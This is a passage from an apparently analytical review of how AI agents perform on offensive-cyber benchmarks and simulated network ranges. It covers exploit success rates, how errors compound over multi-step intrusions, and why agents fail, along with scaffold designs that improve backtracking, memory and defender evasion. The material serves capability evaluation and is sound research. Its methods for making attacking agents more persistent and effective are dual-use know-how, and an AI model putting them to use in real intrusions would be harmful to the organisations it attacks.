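| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and they don't fit the results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The table therefore doesn't show a difficulty level up to which Astra succeeds. Astra's clearest advantage is on the Easy challenges, which Sol mostly failed.

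The Elite category has only seven challenges, so a model with a one-in-three chance on each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts did. They gave Astra source code, its Ultra effort setting and up to 64 subagents, and supervised it without offering ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. That build lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

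The targets and conditions differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that the Elite score may not be the limit of what the model can do with more compute and access to source code.

Results on OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench are consistent with those on FrontierCyber. Previously unknown flaws are involved in 21 of its 22 targets. Astra succeeded on ten targets and Sol on one.

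### Better results with fewer tokens

Better reasoning may explain some of the improvement from Sol to Astra, but these comparisons can't show how much. OpenAI attributes the improvement to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and it also gave Astra a new way to keep notes when its context window fills up. The scores in OpenAI's announcement are each model's best at any effort level, so they don't show how effort affects either model's performance.

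On SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks and Sol 68.7%, with four attempts per task. Astra used only about a quarter as many output tokens, so longer output does not explain its higher score. The programs were developed privately for the test, so Astra is unlikely to have remembered the answers. OpenAI also plotted success on ExploitGym against output tokens. Astra's best score was 42.4% and Sol's was 30.3%, and Astra's efficiency advantage was clearest on shorter solutions.

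Irregular's cost estimate also includes the tokens that the agents read. Assuming the same price per token, Irregular estimated that Astra's API cost per successful solution was roughly a third of Sol's across its three test suites, which include the multi-stage scenarios of CyScenarioBench. Astra's successes would be cheaper only if its tokens cost less than about three times as much as Sol's.

That estimate could reflect more frequent success as well as shorter runs. If both models' runs cost the same on every FrontierCyber challenge, Astra's cost per success would still be 60% lower, because it solved 86 challenges compared with the other model's 34. But Irregular says the successful runs themselves were substantially less expensive, so more frequent success is probably not the whole explanation.

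More reasoning can help a given model, even though a better model needs less of it. GPT-5.6 triggered three times as many flaws in CyberBinGym with maximum reasoning as with none, while Astra beat Sol on SRE-Bench with far fewer tokens. An evaluator therefore can't judge a model's ability from the length of its reasoning. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort tested, so that benchmark can no longer measure what extra effort adds for Astra.

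What a model practises in training may matter as much as how long it reasons. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 score about the same on Anthropic's general capability index (160.73 and 159.46, with widely overlapping error ranges). Yet SecurityWeek reports that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic says it deliberately avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The CyberBinGym results are consistent with this, since Opus 5 nearly matched GPT-5.6 at triggering flaws but produced fewer than a third as many exploits. The gap is smaller on ExploitGym, where OpenAI lists 28.4% for Mythos 5 and 22.0% for Opus 5. The models also differ in other ways, but these results suggest that general ability helps more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

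## Measuring multi-step intrusions in simulated networks

Taking over a company's network usually requires more than one working exploit. An attacker gets onto one machine, searches it for passwords and connections to other machines, takes over the next one, and continues until it reaches its target. A cyber range tests whether an agent can carry out that whole sequence. An agent that does well at exploiting single flaws may do badly on a range, because getting stuck at one step blocks all the later ones.

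### How errors add up

AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of succeeding at each step and any failure ends the run. Its chance of finishing is then p^32. If it can try each step twice, its chance of succeeding at each step rises to 1 − (1 − p)^2.

| Success rate per try | Tries per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 19% |
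| 98% | 1 | 52% |
| 95% | 2 | 92% |

Cutting the error rate from 5% to 2% helps much less than letting the agent recover from its errors. Recovery also adds few steps. At a 95% success rate per try, an agent that can repeat a failed step as often as necessary would attempt about 34 steps on average to complete the chain, including fewer than two repeats. If it had to restart the whole attack after every failure, it would attempt about 83 steps.

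Extra compute can help a great deal in a long attack because it lets an agent investigate its first serious mistake and try something else, where a smaller budget might have forced it to stop. Reasoning training may also help if it teaches a model to notice that a step has failed and work out why.

The 92% figure assumes that the second try is independent of the first. If half of the failures instead happen because the agent lacks some piece of knowledge, and retrying cannot fix them, the chance of finishing drops to 43%.

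In real attacks, some steps are also much harder than others, and some mistakes only show up later. An agent might overlook a password on the third machine and get stuck on the sixth. It then has to realise that it missed something on the third machine, which is harder if compaction has removed the details of its earlier search.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

*Incalmo* (2025) tested several early systems on ten simulated networks and found that they were largely unable to complete attacks spanning more than one machine.

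The Last Ones is a simulated network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). According to The Decoder, the agent starts with network access but no passwords and has to reach a protected database. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It finished 3 of 10 runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16 steps and finished none of its 10 runs.

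Most of that six-step lead came from the three complete runs. They account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The Opus result also suggests that a few hard steps stopped it, rather than a constant risk of error at every step. If the risk had been constant, a model that averaged 16 steps would have completed about a fifth of its runs, and the chance of all ten runs failing would have been only 9%. Evaluators should also report how many runs finished and where the others stopped, because the average number of steps doesn't show either.

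AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and reported that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this as the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April, and finds it much stronger than the early one across a range of cyber benchmarks. The Last Ones alone would be weak evidence of that, because two equally good versions would differ by at least three completions about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5's published result on The Last Ones also changed, from 2 of 10 in The Decoder's early report to 3 of 10 in AISI's May post.

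Cooling Tower is AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. The early version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI cautions against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. When an agent gets stuck early in a multi-step attack, evaluators can't see how it would handle the later steps. They can test those steps by starting some extra runs beyond the obstacle and scoring them separately.

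### Separating the budget from the model

Scores on ranges have risen partly because the models are better and partly because evaluators now allow more tokens. On The Last Ones, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps in runs of 10 million tokens, while Mythos Preview completed 22 in runs of 100 million. The smaller budget probably made little difference to GPT-4o's score, since Epoch AI notes that the model had levelled off far below its token limit, but the same can't be assumed for newer models.

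The effect of a new model can be measured by comparing two models at the same token budget, and the effect of the budget by comparing one model's results at different budgets. At 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed six more steps than Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, gains from larger budgets were roughly log-linear, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a chart in which older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early, while the newest ones climb steeply after the first million tokens.

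The two effects can also reinforce each other. Here is a hypothetical example, with the average number of steps completed:

| | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 8 | 12 |
| Newer model | 10 | 20 |

The newer model with the larger budget completes 12 more steps than the older model with the smaller one. The larger budget alone accounts for four of those steps and the newer model alone for two. The other six require both. An evaluator who tested both models at 10 million tokens would have thought them nearly equal. The larger gains that AISI saw in newer models at higher limits fit this pattern.

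An evaluator needs enough runs at each budget to fill in a table like this. AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only five each up to 100 million. If a model's five longer runs happened to go well, its average would jump at 10 million tokens without any real improvement. Plotting the long runs by themselves over the whole range of budgets is safer.

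Cost isn't much of an obstacle to doing more runs. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder, so ten runs would cost about $850.

More compute can sometimes substitute for a newer model. The security company XBOW compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on its own benchmarks, which mostly involve finding vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder, XBOW found that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often matched or beat Mythos Preview at a lower cost. This works only while the cheaper model is still improving with more compute. A model that has levelled off at step 16 of a range won't reach step 32 with more spending.

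### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route to compromise, so an agent has to find a weakness that the builders overlooked, without knowing whether there is one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

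| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that it is reliable under these conditions, although its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%.

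These figures also show that a single model's score can depend heavily on the time allowed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. If its agents had behaved the same way under a shorter limit, it would have had no successes within five hours and six within 15.4 hours.

A time limit would also have separated the two Astra models, which both have perfect scores. With a limit of 15.4 hours, GPT-6 Astra could have had at most five of its 11 successes. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have been cheaper mainly because it finished sooner, since its median cost divided by its median time is about $11 an hour, compared with $10 for GPT-6 Astra.

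The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is different because Sol never solved the range. It measures the effect of a better model only if Sol's runs had as much time and compute as Astra's successful runs needed. A 15-hour limit on Sol's runs, for example, would have been too short for most of Astra's successes as well.

Constantin reports that, besides running familiar tools, the successful agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This behaviour should help agents complete long chains of steps, since an agent that can repair a broken tool can often turn a failed step into a successful one. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

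The test had three limitations. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect the performance of the public versions, which have safeguards on. No security team monitored the network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

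Repeating the test doesn't reduce the doubt created by the setup error, because all 12 runs could have benefited from the error if it was present in each of them. Only new runs on a corrected network would show how much it helped. The error also shows why evaluators have to read the transcripts to find out how an agent got in when nobody has planned a route.

### CyScenarioBench

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks, shows a smaller but still large improvement between the same generations of model. Irregular measured an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Its average success rate on those nine was about 66%.

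To create each scenario, Irregular studies real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. It then builds a new network to match. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the scenarios remain private so that models can't have seen the answers.

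Irregular also tests skills separately. On short network-attack challenges, Sol succeeded 94% of the time and Astra 100%, so the two models would seem almost equal on those results alone. A 6% failure rate matters much more in a chain, because 21 tasks in a row at 94% each would all succeed only about 27% of the time. Sol's actual scenario score is close to this only by coincidence, since the scenarios aren't made of those challenges. But Astra still failed 41% of its scenario runs despite its perfect score on the short challenges, so the scenarios must require more than skill at single network attacks.

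Epoch AI collected scores for other companies' models and confirmed with Irregular that the scores were comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Mythos 5 36.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. These scores count only completed runs, so a model that always failed at the last step would also score zero.

It is harder to say how much of the gain from 27% to 59% came from the model itself, because Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra gives no token budgets for CyScenarioBench. Irregular also acknowledges that it has not fully explored how inference settings affect performance on the benchmark, and that its tools for measuring how errors build up over long runs are still coarse.

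### AgentCyberRange

Most of these ranges are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an open set of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Of these, 43 are part of an attack route and the other 113 are decoys, so the agent has to decide which machines to focus on. The benchmark also has a separate set of 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, through which an attacker might first get in.

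In the network tests, an agent gets 500 steps and two hours. A program checks which machines the agent has taken over by looking for markers it had to leave on them. The main scores are therefore the share of targets compromised, not the share of attacks completed. In June 2026, the best of six systems, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compromised an average of 31.7% of targets per run and 43.9% at least once across three runs. Those percentages are consistent with 13 and 18 of 41 targets.

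Runs by the same agent often went differently. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to attack a vulnerable messaging service with a standard tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. An evaluator who had seen only the first run might have concluded that the model could not exploit the service.

Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code averaged 15.0%, about half of GPT-5.5's score. The gap could come from the scaffold as well as the model, but not from a difference in token budget, since both appear to have used around 40 million tokens per run. Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Opus refused to continue, so its average may be too high or too low.

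The two-hour limit may have affected some models more than others. Runs averaged 111 minutes for GLM-5.1 and 85 minutes for GPT-5.5, so many of GLM-5.1's runs must have ended at or near the limit. Under a time limit, a slow connection to a model's servers can lower its score even if it needs no more steps or tokens than other models. Evaluators who want to measure ability should therefore set the time limit high enough that the token budget runs out first.

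Telling GPT-5.5 how the network was laid out and which weaknesses to exploit also raised its average score, from 31.7% to 46.3%. Without this information, it knew only the address of the machine where the attack began. Finding the weaknesses was thus part of the difficulty, but even when the agent was told what they were, it left more than half of the targets uncompromised on average.

In one failed attack, agents were supposed to take over a company wiki, recover passwords from it, use them to reach the company's source code, and find a new flaw in that code. They took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never found the rest of the route. More attempts at the later stages could not have helped, because the agents didn't know those stages existed. Liu and colleagues also found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

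*RangeFactory* (2026) measured both effects on a larger scale, with 1,148 ranges built from 287 attack chains. The researchers placed each chain in four networks that differed only in how many unrelated business systems they contained. Going from none to many lowered every model's success rate by about 10 percentage points. The information given to the agent at the start had a larger effect. Kimi K3, the best model tested, completed 15.4% of attacks with the least information and 55.7% with the most. With the same information, the best and third-best models differed by only about 20 points. A published range score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says what the agent knew at the start.

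Each agent in that study had 300 turns and one hour. GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero on Zero Energy with a one-hour limit or AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit. Those ranges may well be easier, but tests with limits this short can't measure how well an agent performs on attacks that take most of a day.

### Adding defenders

Retries are risky when someone is defending the network. In the earlier example, two tries per step gave an agent a 92% chance of completing 32 steps. If each failed try also had a one-in-ten chance of alerting a defender who then shut the agent out, the chance would fall to 79%. An agent that explores widely and learns from its mistakes may do very well on an undefended range but be caught quickly on a defended one. Extra tokens would also help less, because they help partly by allowing retries.

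Some ranges already include defences. In AgentCyberRange, some networks have antivirus software, honeypots (fake targets that reveal an attacker who touches them) or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Agents could change a malicious file after antivirus software deleted it, but they repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs. In Irregular's separate tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra did almost no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it succeeded more than twice as often on multi-stage attacks.

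*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses AI agents as both attackers and defenders. The researchers first tried three models as attackers and chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it was the only one that could sustain a multi-step intrusion at every level of difficulty. Testing the attackers first makes sense because adding a defender reveals little if the agent can't complete the attack on an undefended network. An evaluator can measure how much the defence contributes by running the same range with and without defenders.

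Some evidence also comes from a real network. AISI's engineers and security staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of its research platform. They found a previously unknown misconfiguration in the cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People directed the search, so it doesn't show what an agent would have done alone, but the system was defended and AISI had not built it as a puzzle.

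Evaluators also need to restore the network completely between runs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. In a test, this would give the second model credit for the first one's work and make its token budget look larger than it was. It is also a danger in real attacks for any organisation that has only partly cleaned up after a break-in.

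## Diagnosing planning errors, weak hypotheses and dead ends

An evaluator has to read the transcript and find where a run went wrong before choosing a remedy, because the score doesn't show why the agent failed. In AgentCyberRange, for example, some agents took over a company wiki but didn't search it properly, so a better attack tool would not have helped them.

### Finding the decision that mattered

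The most obvious error in a transcript may not be the one that caused the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs on tasks outside security and found 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run. One error in each run was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331, and another 7% had no effect on anything that followed.

Qi and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting the step where it occurred, without changing any earlier step, would have turned the failure into a success. The critical error is the earliest decisive one. *ReCast* (2026) defines the critical error in nearly the same way and specifies that the agent reruns the task from the corrected step.

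A single rerun is weak evidence, because the agent might succeed or fail by luck. If the evaluator has saved the state of the agent and its target at several points, it's better to restart several times from each point. If an agent succeeds in six of ten restarts from step 20, five of ten from step 30 and none of ten from step 40, the decision that made success unlikely probably came between steps 30 and 40. Doing this for long runs takes a lot of compute, so an evaluator might do it for a few of them and only read the transcripts of the rest.

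*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes runs that failed because of faulty infrastructure. It also doesn't count a first unsuccessful attempt as an error, since trying things is legitimate exploration. Both rules suit hacking transcripts too. Most ideas in hacking fail, so what the agent does after a failure is more informative than the failure.

Software can't yet do this reading reliably. The tool Qi and colleagues built did best overall in their comparison, but it picked the exact critical step only 34% of the time on average, and 24% of the time on software tasks that averaged 120 steps.

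After finding the critical decision, the evaluator should ask whether the agent already had the tools and knowledge to make a better one. If the agent had successfully used the tool that decision required earlier in the run, a missing tool is unlikely to explain the mistake.

### Type A and Type B failures

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to classify failures. They tested five penetration-testing systems with four models on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were 104 web puzzles from XBOW, which usually take one to three steps; 13 practice machines; and GOAD, a simulated Windows network of five machines in which a successful attack takes five to ten steps.

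The researchers then took 40 failed runs from each system, 200 in total. Two researchers coded the runs independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They called a failure Type A if the agent had the right approach but couldn't carry it out, for example because it lacked a tool or used the wrong syntax. In a Type B failure, the agent had adequate tools and knowledge but searched badly or lost track of what it had found.

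| Type | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B | Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| B | Committed to one path too early | 16% |
| B | Kept exploring and never attacked | 12% |
| B | Completed separate stages but failed to connect them | 12% |

Type A accounted for 68% of failures on the web puzzles, while Type B accounted for 79% on GOAD and for most failures on tasks of more than five steps. This makes sense because a longer attack gives the agent more chances to take a wrong turn or forget a finding. But GOAD also involves attacking a different kind of system, so length may not explain the whole difference. The overall split of 42% to 58% also depends on how many runs came from each benchmark.

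To check the classification, Deng and colleagues gave one system, PentestGPT, the tool documentation it had lacked. Its success rate on the web puzzles rose from 27% to 38%. This confirms that missing knowledge caused some failures, but the documentation removed only about 15% of PentestGPT's failures (11 points out of 73). In a later test with a newer model, a much larger set of tools and documentation raised the score from 54% to 68%, removing about 30% of failures. The researchers had attributed 68% of failures to tools and knowledge, far more than either test removed. More documentation might close some of the gap, but an agent given the right tool may also fail for another reason.

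The agent took over two of GOAD's five machines with or without the larger set of tools. You would expect this if most failures there were Type B, although a score out of five can't show small improvements.

### What changed with stronger models

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the five systems' scores on the web puzzles from 27–39% to 40–49%. On GOAD, the four general-purpose systems went from no machines to one, and Cochise, a system designed for such networks, went from one to two. A stronger model therefore helped on both short and long tasks but left most of the long ones unsolved. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, also found that stronger models improved results unevenly.

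Deng and colleagues argue that Type B failures have largely the same underlying cause in every model, but they don't break down the failures by model. Their main evidence is that differences between systems shrink as models improve, which suggests that the systems were mostly making up for weaknesses of older models. They put the reduction at more than half, which slightly overstates it. On the web puzzles, the gap between the best and worst systems fell from 44% of the lowest score to 22.5%, or from 12 percentage points to 9. On the practice machines, they report that the gap narrowed from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, which stayed at four. Across all five systems, the range widened from 4–6 machines to 4–8.

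### A dead end and a recovery

In an abstract example of a Type B failure, an agent knows of three possible routes into a machine, and exactly one of them works. Based on what it has seen so far, route A has a 60% chance of being the right one, B 30% and C 10%. An attempt on the right route succeeds half the time. Each failure on A makes A less likely to be the right route and the others more likely.

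| Failed attempts on A | Chance that A is right | Chance that B is right | Chance that C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 2 | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| 5 | 4% | 72% | 24% |

Suppose B is the right route. One agent assumes each failure came from a small mistake, so it changes an option and tries A again. After ten failures, the chance that A is right is about 0.15%, but the agent keeps trying A until it runs out of tokens and never tries B.

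Another agent also starts with A. After two failures, it compares the routes, sees that B is now twice as likely to work, and switches. It writes down why it left A so that it can return if it later finds something that changes the odds, such as a password that A requires.

Starting with A was reasonable because it was the best option at the time. The first agent's run went wrong at about the third attempt, when B had become the better choice.

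Switching early can also be a mistake. If each attempt on the right route succeeds only 5% of the time, A is still 56% likely to be the right route after three failures, and the agent should stay with it. Failures are also weak evidence against a route if the agent's own script was broken.

### How reasoning could help an agent recover

Extended reasoning might help an agent think of more routes, judge which is most promising, notice when the evidence contradicts its theory, abandon a dead end, or return to an earlier route. The evidence for these five effects is uneven, and much of it comes from scaffolds that force the agent to do these things.

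**Listing rival hypotheses.** On a practice machine called Falafel, PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to crack them without considering another way to log in. PentestGPT v2, built by Deng and colleagues, stopped trying to crack them and found a way around the login check. Across the 13 practice machines, it explored an average of 7.8 branches, compared with 3.2 for the original. But on Falafel, it got the new idea from documentation it looked up. The original's failure looks like premature commitment, a Type B error, but the original may also have lacked the knowledge to think of an alternative.

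*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test outside security, comes closer to measuring what reasoning adds. In one of its tasks, an agent has to turn on a set of lights whose switches affect one another according to hidden rules. The best models almost always succeeded when told the rules. Without them, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded only 44% of the time, so the hard part was working out the rules. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 7.5% of runs at low reasoning effort, 16.7% at medium and 27.5% at high. On a task about conflicting software packages, though, it did worst at medium effort (9.2% at low, 2.5% at medium and 18.3% at high).

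**Estimating how promising a path is.** In a pilot study of 50 runs on GOAD, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many steps remained on each path. Its estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when a whole attack takes five to ten. But it was fairly good at ranking paths from shortest to longest, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. PentestGPT v2 therefore uses only the relative estimates, and combines them with three other measures:

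difficulty = 0.3 × steps remaining + 0.3 × (1 − strength of evidence) + 0.2 × context used + 0.2 × (1 − past success rate)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The system attacks when the difficulty is below 0.3 and gathers more information when it is above 0.6. In between, the model decides. If the difficulty stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the system abandons the branch.

For example, a branch might have the most steps remaining (1.0), weak evidence (0.3), half the context window used (0.5) and a smoothed success rate of about 0.17 after four failures in a row. Its difficulty is 0.78, so the system keeps looking for information. If 70% of the context window were used instead, the difficulty would be 0.82 and the system would abandon the branch, even though nothing about the target had changed.

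**Noticing contradictory evidence.** The evidence on this skill comes only from transcripts. Agents that failed in CyberBinGym often stuck with disproved ideas. In 13 of the 47 failed runs that Xu and colleagues read, Gemini 3 Pro kept repeating invalid actions despite clear negative feedback. Neither study tested whether extended reasoning reduces this error. In the CCTU tests of tool use, extended reasoning seemed to make the problem worse for some models.

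**Abandoning a path.** *MazeRunner* (2026) describes a "depth-first trap", in which repeated failures fill an agent's context and keep it focused on the same branch. That explanation comes from reading logs, but Deng and colleagues varied how strongly their scaffold steered the agent away from difficult branches.

| Penalty for difficulty | Backtracking rate | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 68.4% |
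| 0.25 | 21% | 71.2% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 73.8% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 72.1% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 69.8% |

A moderate amount of backtracking worked best, but the differences are small and come from a tuning set of only 30 runs with GPT-4o. The one practice machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to take over shows the danger of giving up too soon. The way in was through a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified it correctly, but the scaffold abandoned the branch after three failed attempts, which were weak evidence that the route was wrong given how hard the problem was.

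PentestGPT v2 stores a summary of each branch it leaves and reconsiders the branch when it finds a password that might open it. Adding the memory system that stores these summaries raised its GOAD score from three machines to four. The system also records passwords and other findings, so there is no separate evidence that returning to old branches helped.

### Does extended thinking do the same job?

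Deng and colleagues also ran five systems, including PentestGPT v2, on three models with extended thinking on and off, which gives 15 comparisons per benchmark. On the web puzzles, thinking raised the score in all 15, by 3 to 10 points. It added one or two practice machines every time. On GOAD, it added one machine in seven comparisons and made no difference in the other eight. These gains are much more consistent than those in the tests of reasoning effort on CTFs and defensive tasks, perhaps because Deng and colleagues' tasks left more room for improvement.

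The researchers didn't classify the failures in these runs, so the results don't show whether thinking fixed planning errors or helped agents write better commands. Thinking does seem to have done more than replace the scaffold's planning. On the web puzzles, it removed about 14% of the failures in the four older systems and 33% in PentestGPT v2, which already forced agents to compare paths and abandon bad ones. If thinking had mainly helped agents do this, it should have helped PentestGPT v2 less than the older systems.

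### Losing track of the attack

An agent can also choose a sensible path and then forget where it is. In September 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, described four recurring problems in failed runs by VulnBot, a system in which several agents share notes in plain text:

- **Premature success.** VulnBot sometimes declared a stage complete after working out how to do it, without retrieving the flag. In other cases, it had already gained control of the target but thought it had failed, and took a detour that roughly doubled the length of the run.
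- **Confusion between machines.** On long tasks, it mixed up its own machine with the target and searched for the flag on the wrong one.
- **Missed signals.** When the flag appeared in the middle of a long output, the model's summary mentioned only that it had collected some system information.
- **Rigid routines.** It ran the same tools whatever the target, repeated completed stages and questioned flags that it had already found.

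These errors are easy to miss in a summary of the run. If a flag appears in the raw output but not in the agent's notes, the attack worked but the agent misread the result. An evaluator can catch such cases by searching the raw logs for the flag and comparing each command with the machine it ran on.

The researchers' own system, Intentest, keeps its state outside the model's context. It stores confirmed facts in a graph and lets the agent pursue a new idea only if it follows from them. Intentest and VulnBot were compared on a set of web CTFs, both using DeepSeek V4 Pro with up to 40 rounds per task. Intentest solved 88.2% of the tasks and VulnBot solved 44.1%. On the hard tasks, they solved 75% and 25%. These percentages are consistent with 30 and 15 solved tasks out of 34, 12 of them hard.

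It isn't clear how much of that improvement came from the explicit state. The two systems also differ in their tools and in how they divide the work, and the researchers couldn't remove the graph without rebuilding Intentest. When they switched off a separate module that recommends the next step, Intentest solved the same tasks but needed 11 rounds per success instead of 7.

The researchers also didn't count how often each of VulnBot's four problems occurred in either system. They attribute Intentest's few failures to very difficult tasks and, in one case, to a last step that failed after the agent had located the flag file. These explanations are consistent with explicit state reducing confusion, but they don't measure the reduction.

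They also conclude that running out of rounds didn't cause VulnBot's failures, because its failed runs averaged 32.8 rounds out of 40. But the average would be the same if two-thirds of the failed runs had used all 40 rounds and the rest had stopped at about 18, so it can't rule out the round limit as a cause.

A test by Deng and colleagues supports the idea that filling a model's context causes errors. They gave three models 50 short penetration-testing instructions and added realistic tool output before each one. Accuracy was 94% when the context window was up to 40% full, 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. The most common error was ignoring relevant information still in the context. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

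Better memory helps only if the agent is forgetting things. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, added a record of explored areas to two versions of PentestGPT, and neither solved more tasks. The newer version had never repeated its exploration, so it didn't need the record. In the older version, updating the record made the model spend 2.9 times as long reasoning in each cycle. Before adding memory, an evaluator should check the transcripts for cases where the agent found something and later acted as though it didn't know it.

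### Long tasks outside security

Agents have similar problems on long tasks in other fields. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. Success fell slowly at first as they lengthened the tasks, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came at different lengths in different fields, so Deng and colleagues' figure of five steps shouldn't be treated as a general threshold.

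Researchers disagree about how much planning errors contribute to failure on long tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues name planning errors and forgetting as the main problems. Xu and colleagues attribute only two of their 47 failed Gemini runs to planning. They found too little exploration in 38 and memory problems in 27, and they counted some runs in more than one category.

Much of the disagreement is about labels. Xu and colleagues count settling too early on a poor strategy as a failure of exploration, while others might call it a planning error. Their setup may also have caused some of the memory problems. It kept the agent's past actions and their results but deleted its past reasoning, so the agent had to work out its theory of the hidden rules again at every step.

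People classify failures differently even when they use the same labels. When two experts labeled 40 failed runs using Wang, Bai and colleagues' seven categories, their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between categories, such as 16% versus 12% in Deng and colleagues' results, therefore mean little.

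### Why some models level off and others keep improving

Newer models gained more from large budgets in AISI's tests, possibly because older ones spend the extra tokens on a dead end while newer ones try something else. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern outside security. For most models, success levelled off after an initial period of exploration, and models that repeated failed actions more often had lower success rates.

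Lovelace and colleagues tested two models on two practice hacking machines. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 ran in the original PentestGPT, with a person typing in its commands but making no decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in the newer autonomous version. Kimi stalled in all three of its runs after completing seven to nine of 14 subtasks, while Opus completed all 14 in every run.

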